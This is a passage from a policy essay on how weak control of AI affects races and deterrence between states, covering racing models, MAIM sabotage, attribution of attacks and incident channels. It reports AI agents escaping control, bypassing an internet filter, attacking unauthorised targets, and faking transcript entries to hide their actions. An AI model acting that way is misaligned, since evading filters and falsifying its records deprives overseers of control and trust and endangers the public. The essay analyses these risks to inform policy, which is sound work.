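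An isolated machine can't reproduce the thousands of companies and governments that would have to cooperate to stop a real attack, and results from a small network could make defenders overconfident about removing an AI from the internet. But even a modest experiment would replace some of the guesswork about removal with measurements.

The recommendation on operational security is harder to carry out. Generous and colleagues say that training models on public discussions of how to counter them is like giving an enemy America's war plans. According to Lawfare, the defence act requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on keeping foreign states from stealing or sabotaging advanced AI. That guidance would help keep model weights out of a rival's hands, but a model could still learn about American defences from public documents, including RAND's account of what its players lacked.

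Keeping all such plans secret would be a mistake, because water companies, hospitals and cloud providers need to know what to do in an attack. Governments could publish the general plan and keep back the details that would help an attacker most, such as which connections they would cut first and how they would recognise a surviving copy of the AI. They could also favour defences that still work when the AI knows about them, such as manual controls on a dam that it has no way to reach.

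No measure in the table creates a team ready to respond at short notice. Such a team would need engineers who understand AI models, cyber specialists who can get into affected machines, and lawyers who know what the government can order a company to do. It would also need people on call at the main AI developers and cloud companies. The team could arrange in advance for companies to share the kind of information that identified OpenAI's agents in July.

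In the speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), former Pentagon official Mark Beall argued for going further. He called for classified tests of whether AI systems could escape control, early warning of foreign AI programmes, and shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman AI couldn't override. He also said that no army could defeat a superintelligence once it had escaped, but offered no evidence. If he is right, a response team would be useless against such a system. But the agents that escaped in 2026 were far weaker, and people stopped them. A team that practised on systems like those would at least be ready for attacks that are already possible.

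## What weak control means for the race between states

A government that doubts it could stop a hostile AI may decide that its best protection is to build the most powerful AI first. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes roughly this view, calling it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). But coming first helps a state only if it can control what it has built, so a state with weaker control gains less by winning. It may still have reason to race if it is sure that its rival will.

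### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions make it less likely to win. The team with the highest score wins. That team's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

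A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

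*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. More enmity and more teams both make the race more dangerous. A higher *μ* makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
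|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak drops precautions to try to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead in capability takes only a tenth of full precautions.

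Adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. If *μ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks at these values, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The result about knowledge does not show that states should avoid inspecting each other's AI projects, because every team in the model is already racing and none can stay out. If a state can hold back, it matters a great deal whether its rival is racing at all, and inspectors could find that out.

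### What first place is worth

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. The winner keeps control of its AI with probability *p*. In this example, which uses invented payoffs, a winner that keeps control gets 100 and its rival gets −50. If the winner loses control, both get −200. If both states hold back, each gets 20.

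On average, a state that races alone gets

100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200.

If both race, each gets 225*p* − 200. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 150*p* − 200.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The state races alone | −50 | 70 | 97 |
| Both race | −87.5 | 2.5 | 22.75 |
| Only the rival races | −125 | −65 | −51.5 |

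Winning alone is better than letting the rival win alone by 150*p*, where *p* is the chance of control. That difference is 150 with perfect control but only 15 with a 10 per cent chance of control. Even if a state races alone and wins, a 50 per cent chance of control leaves it much worse off than if nobody had raced.

When *p* is below about 0.73, racing alone is worth less than 20, so neither state wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Between about 0.73 and 0.98, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is tempted to race although both would do better if neither did. Above 0.98, both prefer a race to mutual restraint.

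When control is weak, states also need less trust in each other to hold back. When *p* is 0.5, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 35 per cent chance that its rival will too. At a *p* of 0.7, that threshold rises to 84 per cent. Better safety research could therefore break an agreement that depended on fear. Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 makes a race much less dangerous, but it also raises the payoff for racing alone from 10 to 70.

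If a state is certain that its rival will race, it does better to race too, however weak control is. This is true even in this example, where catastrophe is four times as bad as defeat, because holding back wouldn't prevent catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

### What the result depends on

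The 0.73 threshold depends on the value of winning, of restraint and of catastrophe. If each state lost 1,000 instead of 200 to an uncontrolled AI, racing alone would be tempting only when *p* was above about 0.93. If winning were worth 50 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.88. Fear of a rival's victory doesn't change the threshold, but it does mean that states need more trust to hold back. If losing to a controlled AI meant a loss of 150 instead of 50, a state that put *p* at 0.5 would have to be 47 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

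The example also assumes that an uncontrolled AI hurts both states equally. It may hurt its builder more, because it would start on the builder's machines and might know the builder's networks best. If the other state lost only 100, coming second would be better than coming first whenever *p* was below 0.4.

Another doubtful assumption is that racing doesn't affect *p*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, racing lowers it, because a team with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. If that is right, a state has some reason to stay out even if its rival is certain to race. With the payoffs above, joining is worthwhile only if it reduces *p* by less than a third. Suppose the rival would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control if it were unopposed, but the winner of a two-way race would have a 35 per cent chance. A state that joined would get about −121, while one that stayed out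 would get −110.

If advanced AI is dangerous only when developed in haste, a state whose rivals hold back can develop it slowly and safely, so it will be tempted to try. Mutual restraint is easiest to maintain when AI is hard to control even for a developer that takes its time.

Governments also have to act on their own estimates of *p*. If Washington puts it at 0.6 and Beijing at 0.8, Beijing will be tempted to race, and Washington will then want to race because it expects Beijing to. The more optimistic government in effect decides for both, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse".

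### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman also think states face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. They argue that a state would have to survive three dangers to win. A rival might attack to stop the project, the AI might escape control, and if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

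They say that any "non-negligible" probability of these dangers would make both states prefer restraint, but this is too strong. In the invented example, a state that races alone with a 10 per cent chance of losing control still has an expected payoff of 70, far more than the 20 it gets from restraint. Their case is stronger when the dangers are combined. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, and any of them would leave the state with a payoff of −200, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, which is just under the threshold.

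If states are in a trust dilemma, inspections don't have to be perfect, because neither side wants to cheat unless it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. They also cite research suggesting that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. The second condition looks harder to meet now than when they wrote in December 2024, because GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network, is also a commercial product.

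Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. A state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They first cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. Racing is still better whatever the rival does. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Now a state that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

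Equal payoffs give states only a weak reason for restraint, but the argument could be stronger. It uses loss of control partly as a reason to doubt that a winner could dominate its rivals. Loss of control would also expose a state that raced alone to catastrophe, which could push its payoff well below 3.

They have other reasons to doubt that winning would bring domination. A state might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, not just one, and rivals could catch up by stealing its model. They say AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where only the top level would stop a determined and well-funded state. A very rapid improvement in AI could open up a big lead, but it would also make the AI harder to control.

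A race could also undermine the safety research that is supposed to make it survivable. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are much less useful to a developer that feels it can't stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think this situation is unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This gap is the main weakness in the case against racing, since supporters of racing believe they are in exactly that situation.

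Whether China is racing therefore matters a lot. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public words or actions to suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The US government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. China could still have a secret project, but if it doesn't, an American race might cause it to start one.

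### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made what is probably the best argument for racing, because he treated the difficulty of control as a reason to be ahead. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use some of its lead to slow down and work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

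In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is further ahead takes more precautions when capabilities are public, which gives some support to the idea that a lead makes a state safer. But the model assumes that luck determines a team's capability. A state that gets ahead by skipping precautions may already have given up the safety its lead was supposed to provide.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. The plan also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

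The lead may also be too short. The best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trail the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months. If America's lead over China is about the same, American developers could pause for only that long before China caught up. Anthropic's chief executive believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The lead would cover only part of that time, and the United States would need China to slow down for the rest. China's lag could be longer in other skills, or shorter if its companies have better models that they haven't released.

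Another reason to race is that a rival may be less careful. Suppose the United States would have an 80 per cent chance of controlling its AI and its rival only a 50 per cent chance. If the rival raced alone, the risk of an uncontrolled AI would be 50 per cent. If both raced, with an even chance of winning, the risk would fall to 35 per cent and the American payoff would rise from −125 to −42.5. So a state that stays careful under pressure can make the world safer by racing, provided that its rival is racing anyway. However, each government is likely to think it is the more careful one.

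Control may also be easier than pessimists expect. In the example, a race is better than restraint if *p* is above 0.98, and a well-controlled AI could bring economic growth and medical cures sooner. Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down might not help with safety, because researchers need advanced models to study and to do some of the research. This argument was more convincing when models were weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn too little about dangerous behaviour from the models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time would now be useful.

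Some writers also expect advanced AI to make war less likely. In a 2025 RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her essay, among others, when they discuss the idea that AGI might be less prone to the mental limits and emotions that lead people to misjudge a rival. States would benefit only if their officials could tell when the AI was right, and the false report about the Chinese ship suggests that they often can't yet.

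President Trump has summed up the argument for racing as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the example, this is a safe bet only if *p* is close to 1.

### Whether weak control already costs developers capability

Developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that they can't fully use an AI they don't trust. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and the pause lasted two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

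On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. This account comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

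A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own safety tests. An army could have the same problem with an AI that scored well in tests but couldn't be trusted with tools, and might find a less capable model that followed orders more useful.

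OpenAI seems to have lost little so far by stopping. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that leading models can handle grows by only about 7 per cent in two weeks. By 1 December, AISI had tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect, so concern about control may not have been its only reason for stopping. A company can postpone a product launch much more easily than a government can postpone using a weapon in a war.

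Amodei wants developers to slow down deliberately. His reasons, set out in his September essay, are the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since the summer. He proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

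OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but the most capable models would still be running inside the companies, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Outsiders would also know less about those models.

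Amodei doesn't want China to overtake the United States during a slowdown in AI development. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers).

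A slowdown that preserved America's lead would be less attractive to China than one that treated both countries equally. If China valued such a deal at −20 instead of 20, it would be tempted to race alone whenever *p* was above 0.6. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reacted angrily to the proposal, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected a slowdown.

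In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for a law on advanced AI, including risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A law that applied only to American companies would use up their lead over China, so it could slow them down for long only if China slowed down too.

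Evaluators inside companies could help American developers trust one another to keep to a slower pace. The United States and China would find it harder to check on each other, because each would have to reveal something about its most valuable technology. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but showing them that much may give away military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research that finds this tradeoff is the main reason arms control agreements are so rare. They think states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets to avoid a race to superintelligence. That probably depends on how likely each government thinks it is to lose control of its own AI.

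## What weak control means for deterrence between states

A government that can't inspect a rival's AI project may threaten the rival instead, but a threat works only if it comes with a promise of safety for complying. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a warning to shoot if someone takes another step also has to imply that stopping is safe. A state with weak control over its own AI may be able to carry out its threats, but it can't be sure of keeping the promise, because the AI might harm a rival that complied.

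Suppose a state warns that it will retaliate if its rival sabotages its AI project. The rival sees a 60 per cent chance of retaliation, which would do it 100 units of damage. If holding back is safe, the threat works unless the rival expects to gain more than 60 from sabotage. Now suppose the rival also sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI will escape and do it the same amount of damage, and thinks sabotage would prevent this. Holding back now has an expected loss of 30, so any other gain above 30 makes sabotage worthwhile. Once the chance of escape passes 60 per cent, sabotage is worthwhile even without any other gain, so the threat no longer deters the rival.

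The promise is even weaker if a state uses AI agents to prepare its own attacks. GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in AISI's simulations, so an agent ordered to wait inside a rival's power grid might attack early.

### Why a rival might attack first

In the AI race, a preventive attack would aim to slow or stop a rival's progress towards more advanced AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller focuses on this route to war because it seems to him most closely linked to governments' decisions about AI. He compares a state that expects to lose the race with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Citing his RAND colleagues Burdette and Demelash, he adds that the winner might also attack to keep its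 lead.

Weak control gives a rival reason to fear the project whether or not the developer keeps control. If it does, the rival may face a far stronger enemy, and if it doesn't, the rival may face an AI that nobody can call off. Under the race payoffs above, a state that lets its rival race alone expects to lose about 52 if the rival has a 99 per cent chance of keeping control, but 125 if that chance is only 50 per cent. A developer that admits its control is poor may therefore alarm its rivals more than one that boasts of its power.

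China isn't necessarily about to bomb American data centres. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, then steal what it can and make better use of the technology. He also thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an advanced AI built by an American company. That doubt would reduce their fear of American domination, but it should make an accident more worrying.

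### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that states could use this fear to restrain one another. Under its scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

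The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

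Their clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. They choose it because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and because it is a likely way to lose control, since people would supervise very little of the work. They argue that even the developer's allies would have good reason to worry about it.

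The sabotage is supposed to escalate gradually to give the other side chances to back down. The right-hand column below is not part of the proposal.

| Step | What the rival does | What could go wrong if control is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Steals information about the project | Spies may mistake a safety problem for a weapon |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils training runs | The developer can't tell tampering from misbehaviour by its own AI |
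| Open cyberattack | Disrupts a data centre's power or cooling | The attack may also disable the systems that monitor the AI |
| Physical strike | Destroys data centres | Logs and staff needed to find escaped copies may be lost |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | The two states can't cooperate against an escaped AI |

MAIM's supporters want to keep the process limited through data centres built far from cities, AI-assisted inspections, and talks about which projects each side would find intolerable. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance. The scheme depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

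Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. MAIM fits weak control better than most forms of deterrence, because a saboteur can destroy a server whether or not the developer controls the model running on it. But the threat is useful only before the AI escapes. After that, destroying the developer's data centre may leave copies running elsewhere, and it may remove the best tools for finding them.

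### How would anyone know when to strike?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. David Abecassis raises a similar objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A model that is better at ordinary programming is also better at AI research, so a developer can get close to a recursion without announcing one. He thinks a recursion might then move too quickly for anyone to stop.

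Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, months or years pass between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. The United States has said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack. It has not specified how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid.

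The comparison with the power grid offers limited reassurance, because everybody would notice if the grid went down, but a government might not know that a rival's researchers had stopped supervising their AI. AI already helps to build its successors, and it would be hard to say exactly when its role became intolerable to China.

Even if both sides agreed on the limit, they might not be able to tell whether anyone had crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney mention hidden data centres and training spread over many sites, and add that a foreign government might misjudge even a project it could see clearly. Developers themselves often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, as Abecassis notes, and better tools can make a finished model much more capable.

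False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose spies correctly identify 90 per cent of real bids for dominance and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless projects. If 5 projects in 100 are real bids, the spies will flag an average of 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their warnings will be wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to a mistaken attack, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would be just as hard to observe without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, since a state has to know that a rival has crossed the limit before it can credibly threaten to respond, and it needs inspections to know that.

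The reply is right that MAIM didn't create the danger, but a public policy of sabotage wouldn't necessarily reduce it, and could increase it if officials felt obliged to act on a doubtful warning. Abecassis would instead set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would be easier to check and would stop a project before there was any AI to escape, but it would also delay AI's benefits.

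### Would sabotage work?

A threat to stop a project is a weak deterrent if the project can recover. Abecassis points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows the projects but does not stop them. Wildeford and Delaney add that computing may become more dispersed, which would leave fewer decisive targets.

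In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a few months' delay would achieve much. He also expects sabotage by human insiders to become harder as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but that would take time and money it wanted to spend on AI.

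When control is weak, delay has some value of its own. If sabotage cuts the speed of a 24-month project by a quarter, the project will take 32 months, which gives researchers eight more months to work on control. They may not use the time that way, though, because a developer under attack may move its safety staff to security work and stop sharing results with outsiders.

The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that China would risk nuclear war by attacking American data centres, and might decide that American dominance was the lesser danger. Mowshowitz argues that MAIM works only if every state knows that its rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. Governments have often failed to act on such warnings. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

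Hendrycks and Khoja answer this kind of doubt, though they don't mention Mowshowitz by name. They say intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rival AI projects and prepare cyberattacks, and that officials will take stronger measures as they come to understand the stakes. They also reject an objection from Mueller and two RAND colleagues, who argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by letting a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. In their view, MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one, because a state that ignores repeated sabotage and refuses to negotiate has revealed its intentions.

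That last argument assumes the state is choosing to carry on. If its AI has escaped, the work may continue after the government has ordered everyone to stop, and the rival will see what looks like the defiance that counts as proof of hostile intent under MAIM.

### An attack that nobody ordered

If an American company's model escaped, copied itself to hijacked servers and cut the power in three Chinese provinces while looking for more hardware, Chinese investigators would find code from an American model and traffic from American machines. They would find the same evidence if the Pentagon had launched the attack.

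The US government may not know what has happened either. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the White House denies within hours that the AI is American and then has to correct itself, Chinese officials won't believe its next statement. It would do better to admit that it doesn't know yet, even though that is difficult to say to a country whose hospitals have no electricity.

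While the attack continues, Washington might tell Beijing that the company has ordered the AI to stop, and then another Chinese province would lose power. American commanders would also put their own networks and forces on alert in case the AI attacked them or China retaliated. Those precautions would look to Beijing like preparations for war.

A denial does little to help, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. Suppose Beijing starts out 60 per cent sure that Washington ordered it. These invented figures show how much various American responses should change Beijing's confidence.

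| What Washington does | Chance it would do this if guilty | Chance it would do this if innocent | Beijing's new estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies ordering the attack | 95% | 100% | 59% |
| Refuses to hand over the weights and logs | 95% | 50% | 74% |
| Hands over the weights and logs | 5% | 50% | 13% |
| Had warned Beijing of the escape before the attack | 2% | 30% | 9% |

A refusal to share the weights is the most troubling case. An innocent government has good reasons to refuse, since the weights may be worth billions of dollars and could teach China how to attack American systems, yet refusing makes it look guilty. An early warning is the most convincing response and reveals far less, but Washington can give one only if the company notices the escape and reports it.

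Washington could offer other evidence that is hard to fake. It could cut the power to the company's data centres. Foreign satellites might be able to confirm the shutdown, and no government would do this lightly in the middle of its own offensive. If the AI was also attacking American hospitals, Washington could let Chinese experts examine the damage. It could also share the stolen passwords and server addresses found on its side, so that Chinese investigators could compare them with their own records. This kind of exchange settled the question between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

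Logs are more useful if the developer has prepared for others to distrust them. Each day it could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the code with a neutral organisation. Investigators could later check that nobody had rewritten the logs after the attack. They would still have to ask whether the entries were true when written and whether a secret military order might be recorded elsewhere. OpenAI's agents, for example, put faked entries in dozens of transcripts.

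The evidence may also point to the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and ask whom a state should punish if the attacker is "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator". A third state could also attack China with a stolen American model, and the US government would have to explain the attack.

Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, because leaders have to decide to fight. An escaped AI could kill people and destroy property without anyone deciding it should, but a war would still require Chinese leaders to conclude that the United States was behind the attack, or that it was too dangerous to wait and find out. He sets aside the possibility of AI seizing weapons on a large scale and starting a war itself, which he considers unlikely in the near term and avoidable.

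If governments accepted an AI's escape as an excuse for an attack, states would use it to cover deliberate attacks. A victim could reduce this temptation by holding the developer's government responsible for the damage in every case, but retaliating militarily only when it had good evidence that the attack was deliberate. A government whose AI had escaped would then owe compensation and help with the clean-up. It would still have some reason to hide the escape, so the penalty for concealment should be much heavier than the penalty for the accident.

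### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. Each also promised to try to make any nuclear weapon involved harmless. The government responsible would probably know that one of its warheads was missing, but it may not have that advantage with AI.

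On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold regular talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's statement the next day called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

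Washington can't use the channel to pass on a warning it hasn't received. Clayton's task force is still working out how companies should report incidents, and the Medicare case shows how long companies can take to report them. Until companies report escapes quickly, the channel will probably be more useful after an attack than before one.

The channel could also help officials rule out explanations. If they had suspected a Chinese model during the November outages, a quick question to Beijing would have been much safer than a public accusation. To be useful in a real attack, the channel would need to work when the telephone and internet didn't, and to have engineers on each side who could compare technical evidence within hours. Practice would also help, ideally with a harmless incident that one side planted for the other to trace.

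### Resilience instead of sabotage

States could also try to make attacks less tempting without threatening one another's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller's version, AGI Rideout, draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, and keep its options open for a world with advanced AI. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

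As examples, Mueller's earlier chapter lists defences against incoming attacks, concealment, stronger protection and spare capacity, including in allied countries. But a country pays for nearly all of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the country has left unprotected. Unlike a threat, though, these defences don't depend on identifying the attacker.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, combines resilience with a proposal that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a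 single moment when it must attack or submit.

Hendrycks and Khoja take the opposite view of resilience. They fear that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic, since neither side could see or stop what the other was doing.

Both sides of this argument mainly consider AI that a state controls. If control is weak, what a country makes resilient matters a great deal. Stronger power grids and water systems help against any attacker and threaten nobody. But a data centre that can survive a Chinese missile, with its own power supply and copies of its models in three other places, is also harder for the American government to shut down if the AI in it stops obeying. Concealment and dispersal would also make escaped copies harder to find. A resilience strategy for AI projects therefore needs a shutdown mechanism that only the owner can use, and nobody has shown how to build one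 that an advanced AI couldn't disable.

Mazarr's promise not to attack also covers only what governments choose to do, so it would not reassure a Chinese leader worried that an American AI might escape by accident. The promise would be more useful if each country also agreed to warn the other about escaped AIs and help contain them.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence would not let a state dominate nuclear powers, contrary to what much of the case for sabotage assumes. Nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against an American invasion, and Fearon doesn't think AI will change that.

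To escape this threat, an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly every one that was launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely. To destroy them all, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles, then hit every one in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived.

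A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either. The defender could send weapons by underwater drone or smuggle small ones into the attacker's cities beforehand. It could also add decoys, choose its plans at random so that no computer could predict them, and protect its communications with printed codes. Fearon accepts that the rush to take such measures could itself be expensive and dangerous.

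If he is right, states have much less reason to fear a rival that keeps control of its AI. In the race example, suppose the harm from losing to a controlled AI is 10 instead of 50, while the harm from an uncontrolled AI is still 200. With a 90 per cent chance of control, a state that lets its rival race alone then faces an expected harm of 29 instead of 65. Lost control accounts for 20 of the expected harm in both cases, so its share grows from about a third to more than two-thirds. Nuclear deterrence would remove much of the fear of domination and leave the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI as the main motive for a preventive attack.

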